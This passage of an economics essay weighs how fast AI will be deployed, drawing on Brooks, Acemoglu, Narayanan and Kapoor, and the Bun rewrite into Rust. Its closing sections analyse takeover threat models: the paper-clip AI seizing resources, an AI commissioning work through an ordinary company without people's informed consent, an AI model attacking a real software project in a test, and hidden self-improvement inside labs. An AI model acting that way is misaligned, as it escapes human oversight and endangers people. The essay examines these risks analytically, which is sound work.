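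In the replacement rule, the dip is part of the integration cost, though the firm loses output instead of spending cash. The dip can also slow diffusion. Brooks observed that some firms wait to see how new software works out for others. For the first few years, those firms may see the dip.

### Does software need 20 years?

The user surveys fit well with Brooks's 2017 premise that software can spread fast because another copy costs almost nothing. He seems to have seen generative AI that way until recently. In *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots* (May 2025), he listed the prediction errors behind each fashion. He listed misjudging the speed of deployment under humanoid robots, while the errors he listed under generative AI were judging competence from a single performance and treating the technology as magic.

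His 2026 claim that software typically needs 20 years or more to reach mass adoption is harder to defend. If mass adoption means that most people use a program, ChatGPT and its rivals reached it among working-age Americans in less than four years. The claim may yet prove right if mass adoption means that most firms have reorganized their work around the program, which is the obstacle Brooks describes. Only a quarter of American firms use AI, and most adopters surveyed around the end of 2025 used it in just a few functions.

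Brooks bases the 20 years mainly on the Unix and Linux operating systems. Bell Labs began work on Unix in 1969, and companies were selling versions of it 15 years later, but Microsoft Windows became dominant. Linux, a free system modeled on Unix, followed in 1991. Brooks writes that every graduate student in computer science had heard of it within five years, but that Microsoft did not adopt it until 2012, when Linux was 21 years old.

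Microsoft's adoption of Linux is a strange end point for measuring how fast Linux spread, because Microsoft sold Windows, the main competitor, and so had more reason than almost any other company to hold out. In 2012 it began to let customers run Linux on its cloud service, largely because so many of them already used it. IBM had announced in 2000 that it would spend $1 billion on Linux the following year, and the first phone with Google's Android, which is built on Linux, went on sale in 2008. The starting point is also early, since the developers did not release version 1.0 until 1994. The first Android phone went on sale 14 years after that release, and big companies were running Linux on their servers well before 2008.

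Linux does support Brooks in another way. It spread on new servers and phones, where nobody had to give up an existing system. It has never become common on office desktops, even though it is free, because firms already used Windows and would have had to replace the programs written for it and retrain their staff.

### Can AI make its own adoption cheaper?

Unlike Linux, generative AI can help rewrite a firm's old programs to work with it. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used generative AI to move Bun, a widely used set of tools for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. According to a Russian news report, *Bun завершил перенос с Zig на Rust* (2026), Sumner ran up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude at once, some writing code and others looking for errors. They converted 535,496 lines in 11 days, and the result passed all of Bun's existing tests on six platforms.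 Sumner estimated that three developers would have needed about a year.

At Anthropic's usual prices the work would have cost about $165,000. If a developer costs $200,000 a year, three would have cost $600,000, so the saving in money was large but much smaller than the saving in time. Sumner also has an interest in the result, because he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. Sumner (2026) discloses this in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, and also that he used a version of Claude that was not yet public.

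At Bun, work remained after the code was written. In *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, Lockwood (2026) found no stable release of the new version by July 27, more than ten weeks after Sumner's team had merged it into the main code. Anthropic was already using the new version in its own coding tool, so it worked. But in the 18 days before Lockwood wrote, the number of changes proposed by Bun's automated account and still awaiting a decision grew from 1,277 to 2,475.

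Bun also had thorough automated tests to check the new code. Most firms have no such tests for their accounting procedures or production lines, so they would have more to check by hand.

How much AI can speed up its own adoption also depends on how much of the integration cost is programming. The factory in the earlier example turned down a $100,000 machine because integration would cost $200,000. The machine would have saved $40,000 a year, but the factory required a saving of $45,000. Suppose AI did all the programming for free. If programming made up half of the integration cost, the required saving would fall to $30,000 and the factory would buy the machine. If programming made up a tenth, and the rest went on rewiring, retraining and lost production, the required saving would be $42,000 and the factory still wouldn't buy it.

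## What does slow deployment imply for AI's economic effects and dangers?

In 2024, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu published a similar calculation for a whole economy rather than one factory. His method makes it easy to see how much a forecast depends on the speed of deployment.

### Where speed enters the forecast

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, multiplied three numbers:

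productivity gain = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those profitable to automate within ten years × average cost saving

The formula follows from Hulten's theorem in economics. If one part of the economy becomes cheaper to run, national productivity rises by the saving multiplied by that part's share of output. The theorem is reliable for small changes but less so for large ones.

Acemoglu took the share of tasks exposed to AI, 19.9%, from a study that compared job tasks with what language models could do. He took the share of those tasks worth automating within ten years, 23%, from research on computer vision. Experiments with writers and customer-support staff suggested an average saving in labor of 27%. Labor makes up a little over half of costs, so the saving in total cost is 14.4%.

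Multiplying the three gives the figure Acemoglu published, a gain of 0.66% over a decade, or less than 0.07% a year. He thought even this was probably too high, because the experiments had used tasks that are easy to learn, so he reduced it to 0.53%.

The middle number depends on the speed of deployment. The table shows what happens if firms automate every exposed task within the decade, and what happens if AI can do twice as many tasks and saves twice as much on each.

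| | Firms automate 23% of exposed tasks | Firms automate all exposed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's exposure and saving | 0.66% | 2.9% |
| Exposure and saving both doubled | 2.6% | 11.5% |

Faster deployment can therefore raise Acemoglu's estimate by a factor of at most 4.3. Anyone who expects AI to transform the economy within ten years must also expect it to become much more capable. Better AI would likewise need faster deployment, since the better AI in the second row adds less at 23% automation than the weaker AI does when every firm uses it fully.

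Some of the inputs already look dated. The exposure and savings figures describe the language models of 2023. Acemoglu's first two numbers imply that AI would do 4.6% of all tasks within ten years, but Bick and his co-authors estimate that generative AI may already have assisted a similar share of American work hours in late 2024. Assisting with a task is less than automating it, but the 27% saving was also measured among workers whom AI assisted. So use may have reached Acemoglu's ten-year level in about two years.

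The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) replaces his single ten-year share with an adoption curve based on earlier technologies. It projects output gains of 1.5% by 2035, nearly 3% by 2055 and 3.7% by 2075, so less than half of the eventual gain would arrive in the first ten years.

Both estimates mostly count savings on work that people already do. *contra acemoglu on ai*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Acemoglu gives too little weight to other channels, such as new tasks that AI makes possible. This is a fair criticism of a long-run forecast, but it matters less over ten years if new products also spread slowly.

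Speed may matter even more for jobs. In a model by Esposito and Zhang, AI lets firms make the same product with fewer hours of work. This lowers prices and raises sales, but firms need time to expand. Paid hours fall by 4.6% if the whole productivity gain arrives at once, but by only about 0.25% if it is spread over seven years, because firms then expand almost as fast as they automate. The exact figures depend on how slowly firms are assumed to grow, but the mechanism is plausible. It implies that slow deployment protects workers as well as delaying the benefits.

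### The case for decades

The best-known argument for slow change since Brooks's is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades.

They divide the process into stages that run at different speeds. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. People and firms then decide to adopt the products, and diffusion continues as organizations and laws change around them. Fast invention does not remove the limits on the later stages.

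Safety is one of those limits. The health-software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it in a hospital. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to move slowly. Coordination is another. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor point to air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the drawbacks of the delay.

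In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan argues that slow adoption would also hold back innovation. AI developers have already used most of what they can learn from the internet, he says, so AI must now learn by doing. His example is the self-driving car, which took decades. Brooks, by contrast, had treated deployment as a step that follows research.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not depend on Brooks's. He generalized from robots and factories he knew, while they draw on economic history and on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's work on how technologies spread through economies. But both arguments rely on the example of factory electrification, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they shared no evidence.

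Narayanan and Kapoor say a breakthrough in AI's abilities should not make anyone more skeptical of their view, because they predict slow effects even if abilities improve quickly. That is consistent, but it means only data on AI use and its effects can test their view. They also admit that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) keep the central claim that human and organizational change will set the pace. They now give more attention to the possibility that AI will automate AI research. The 2025 guide set this possibility aside because better technical design could not remove obstacles outside the system. They plan to test it regularly. In the first test, expert reviewers rejected the research papers AI agents had produced.

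They also object to treating the obstacles as permanent. If clinical trials delay the benefits of AI-designed drugs, they want to ask how testing could become faster. The length of the delay then depends partly on policy, as Brooks himself concluded about electric cars.

### The case for faster diffusion

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted and researchers then checked and revised, separates three questions on which forecasters disagree. The first is whether today's methods will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. The second is how fast such AI would spread, and the third is how fast it would keep improving. Someone who forecasts AGI by 2030 and someone who forecasts no major effect on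 jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

AI researchers seem to expect a long gap between AI being able to do all work and AI actually doing it. In a 2023 survey, their median date for a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task was 2047, but for the full automation of labor it was 2116. Part of the 69-year difference probably comes from how the survey worded the questions, so it is a poor measure of how long researchers expect deployment to take.

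*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) describes the opposite expectation, that superintelligence would transform the world very soon after it arrived, even though electricity and the internet took decades. People who expect this have several reasons for thinking superintelligence would spread faster than earlier technologies.

One reason deployment might speed up is that capable AI could do the work of integration itself. Sarma and colleagues trace this argument to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who expects advanced systems to adapt to each organization and learn on the job. They also cite a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which partial automation speeds up further automation. The use of AI to rewrite old programs gives the argument some early support. Narayanan and Kapoor's best answer is that many obstacles lie outside the technology,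 since a better model cannot change a liability law or make a patient in a trial recover sooner. This is convincing for medicine but less so for office work, where the main obstacle is often a firm's own procedures, which it can change whenever doing so is profitable.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *Thoughts on AI progress* (December 2025) that AI workers could join a firm much as new staff do. American employers hire about five million people a month without rebuilding their operations each time. An AI that could do an office worker's job would be easier to bring in than a person, because it could read all the firm's documents in minutes and share what it learned with every other copy.

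Under the replacement rule, Patel's AI worker is about as easy to integrate as a new employee. The best reply is that hiring people is easy because managers, insurers and courts already know how to deal with them. The history of electric power also suggests that a firm that just swaps a person for an AI may miss the larger gain from reorganizing, as factory owners did when they just swapped a steam engine for a motor. But the firm could still save a lot in wages, and quickly.

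Patel also concluded that modest use of AI so far is a sign of missing abilities and that people who blame slow diffusion are making excuses. Some of the evidence in the RAND review supports this. In a trial by the research organization METR, experienced programmers using the AI tools of early 2025 took 19% longer to do their work, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Consultants at Boston Consulting Group did better with GPT-4 on tasks within its abilities and worse on a task outside them.

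AI's missing abilities cannot fully explain its slow adoption, because Bick and his co-authors found that people doing nearly identical work differ in whether they use AI. Still, Patel's point weakens any forecast that extends today's adoption curves. If firms hold back mainly because AI cannot yet do the whole job, use could rise sharply once it can.

Brooks's case for slow deployment looks strongest in physical industry, but *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, disputes it even there. They expect AI to direct human workers first, which would raise output before robots were ready. Later, robots would build more robots and factories, so production could grow faster and faster.

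The usual precedent for rapid conversion is the Second World War. The American government stopped civilian car production in February 1942, and car companies switched to making weapons. Ford's new bomber plant at Willow Run started slowly but was completing about one B-24 an hour in 1944. American military aircraft production rose from about 19,000 in 1941 to about 96,000 in 1944.

This shows that high stakes can shorten delays that look fixed in peacetime. But the government ordered the old market closed, guaranteed to buy the new product, and paid for much of the conversion. That removed the thousands of separate decisions that slow deployment in the factories Brooks describes, and that SpaceX and Waymo also avoid. A government that saw AI as decisive for its security might do the same. Without such a buyer, each factory owner would again weigh the savings against the cost.

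### What the economy shows so far

Technology companies are investing far more in AI than anyone did in earlier AI booms. According to Sarma and colleagues, Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and similar firms were spending more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure by 2025.

Spending on data centers shows that a few rich companies can install expensive hardware quickly. It is weak evidence of how fast other firms put AI to use, which Brooks expects to take decades.

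National productivity figures cannot yet settle the dispute either. Acemoglu's estimate implies that AI will add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Even full adoption within a decade would add about 0.3 points a year if his other assumptions held. Productivity growth varies by more than that from year to year for other reasons.

The evidence on jobs is mixed. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs. Sarma and colleagues report that Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found minimal effects on Denmark's labor market through early 2024.

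Esposito and Zhang found no relation between exposure to AI and jobs gained or lost at American workplaces up to early 2026. Their model predicts this result when AI spreads gradually, but they acknowledge that the data would look the same if AI had no effect on employment.

If AI is affecting jobs, the effect should appear first in hiring. A firm with a vacancy, like one that needs a new machine anyway, only has to compare the cost of its options, here using AI or hiring a person. Replacing someone who already does the job well also means giving up an arrangement that works. Hiring of young people could therefore fall well before layoffs become widespread, even if AI spreads slowly.

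### Wiring and paper clips

Brooks also used slow deployment to dismiss some of the dangers of AI. In 2017 he discussed a thought experiment made famous by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI with the goal of making paper clips seizes more and more of the world's resources. Brooks called this a "nutty fantasy" because he expected people to still be handling the physical wiring of factories decades later.

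On this argument, a system that set out to turn the world's resources into paper clips would have to take over mines, steelworks and factories and change what they make. Rewiring them would require the cooperation of many people, who could refuse.

The claim about factories is well founded, as the history of PLCs shows. The last step is weaker, because people can refuse only if they know that something is wrong. Electricians rewire a plant because a customer pays them, and they rarely see the customer's whole plan. An AI that could place orders and pay bills through an ordinary company might get a lot built without anyone's informed consent. Davidson and Hadshar's first stage, in which AI directs human workers, would make such an arrangement routine.

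Brooks's argument is stronger as a point about AI's dependence on people. As long as people maintain the power stations and chip factories, an AI that destroyed humanity would soon lose its electricity and spare parts. Until robots can do that maintenance, this dependence is a real obstacle for a system that plans ahead. It doesn't protect against a system that acts without considering its own survival, or against a person who uses AI to cause mass deaths.

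Many serious harms don't require new factories. Sarma and colleagues note that dangerous abilities in hacking or biology can matter before a system is widely used, which is why several AI companies tie their safety measures to what a model can do. A criminal needs access to only one capable model, and the computers they would attack already exist. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, an AI model with internet access attacked a real software project.

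Slow replacement can make such attacks worse. A factory that still runs Windows 3.0 will not get a security update, and a manufacturer that plans three software upgrades every twenty years cannot respond quickly to a newly discovered weakness. Some of this equipment is safe because it isn't connected to the internet. But attackers can immediately use new AI against equipment that is connected, while defenders have to wait for it to be upgraded or replaced.

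AI companies can also use their own systems to build better ones. They don't need outside customers to do this, and they can change their own procedures whenever they like. Sarma and colleagues describe how progress could be fast inside laboratories but have little effect on the wider economy. Some researchers find this possibility especially worrying because outsiders would see few signs of it. Such progress would still depend on chips and power supplies, so part of Brooks's argument about hardware applies. But a company could make large gains with the computers it already has.

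Narayanan and Kapoor write in their guide that AI's risks, like its benefits, arise when AI is deployed, not when it is developed. This is true only if "deployed" is broader than Brooks's sense of regular use at scale and includes even a single test with internet access or private use inside a laboratory. They also argue that people can keep AI under control without first solving the problem of giving it the right goals. They treat this as separate from their economic argument, and their case for safety does not rely mainly on slow diffusion.

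Brooks was also calm because he expected less capable, merely annoying machines to come long before dangerous ones, so that people would have plenty of experience by then. This fits badly with the seventh sin. If AI models improve every few months but take twenty years to come into wide use, developers will have built several more generations before most people have much experience with one, so slow deployment would delay the warnings as well as the harms.
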